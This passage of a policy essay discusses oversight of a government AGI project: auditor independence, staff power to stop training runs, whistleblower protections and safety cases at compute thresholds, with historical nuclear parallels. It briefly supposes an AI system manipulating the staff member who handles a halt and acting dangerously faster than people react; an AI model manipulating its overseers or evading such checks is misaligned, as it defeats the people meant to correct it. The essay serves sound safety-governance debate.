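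This is far more scrutiny than Los Alamos had. The evaluators might have caught a mistake like the one about electron temperature, because they are inside long enough to learn how a company's staff reason and do not work for the company. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station in banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. The regulators in the Apollo programme were in a similar position after 1967.

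The accord's outside auditors may be weaker still, since each company chooses and pays its own, and an auditor who is too strict could lose the contract. Having the government assign the auditors would remove that incentive to be lenient, but it would help little if the government also ran the project.

In a classified project, reviewers would need security clearances and could not publish, so the public would lose the kind of criticism that Adrian Kent made of the Brookhaven panel. Reviewers would instead have to report to someone with power over the project, such as the board or a committee of Congress. The government could also remove a critic by withdrawing his clearance. It withdrew Oppenheimer's in 1954, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the complaints against him. Someone outside the project should therefore decide who may review it.

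There may also be too few independent reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting the board from independent organizations such as METR, and expects that many company researchers would already have joined the project. If the best outside critics joined it too, hardly anyone would be left outside to check the project's work.

### Protecting people who object

The staff who train a system will usually be the first to notice something wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any of them should be able to stop a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord. They would call a designated colleague, who would stay away from the system so that it could not manipulate him. Whoever stopped the run would have to justify the decision, perhaps within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause.

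Staff might use this power carelessly or to sabotage the project. Honest mistakes would cause only a modest delay. If 300 researchers each stopped the work by mistake for one hour a year, the project would lose less than 13 days. Sabotage is harder to rule out, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff request a pause but not impose one. That would protect better against spies but be slower in an emergency, and nobody knows how quickly a dangerous system might act.

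Less urgent disagreements need a different procedure. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee with a safety concern can have three experts review it, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would let AGI staff remain anonymous by having someone else argue their case, because fear of punishment has often kept people from using such procedures. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a disaster that has never happened, so she suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

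Legal protection would have helped Rotblat, whom the security staff at Los Alamos accused of spying when he asked to leave. It might not have helped Leo Szilard, the physicist who organized a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Nobody stopped the scientists from signing, but Groves held the petition back and Truman never saw it. A right to object does little good unless the objection reaches someone who can act on it. American intelligence agencies already have a system for sending urgent warnings to the President and other senior officials at the same time. In its first year, the system cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting it for AI.

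Aschenbrenner's version of the project would make dissent harder. He expects constant monitoring of the researchers and limits on their freedom to leave, with good reason, since a single departing researcher could take very valuable secrets. But Rotblat could at least resign, and a project that prevented resignations would lose one of the few signs that its own staff had stopped believing in it.

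### Judging each larger system afresh

A safety case for one system may not hold for a more capable one, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require a new report at regular intervals. The project would also have to write one whenever a system showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever the project increased its effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms.

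How often the last of these happens depends on the size of the step. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to reassess its models whenever effective computing power doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. Over a hundredfold increase, that comes to six assessments for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and two for Google DeepMind. Frequent checks make a dangerous ability less likely to appear between them, but one that emerges suddenly could still go undetected.

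Frequent approvals can also become routine. Each new system would be only a little more capable than the last, which had caused no disaster, and the people asking for permission would say so. The American government avoided this with the hydrogen bomb, when Gregory Breit's group worked through the ignition problem again from first principles. That took time, and Aschenbrenner expects an AGI project to reach a stage when the situation changes every week. He thinks years of careful evaluation would be useless by then, and compares the task to fighting a war.

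If he is right about the speed, the board would often have to choose between approving a system it did not understand and stopping the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the project may be able to train very advanced systems before anyone can make a sound safety case for them. She would still require one before the project continued, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A pause could last years, and the government would have to accept it even if it believed China was still working on AGI.
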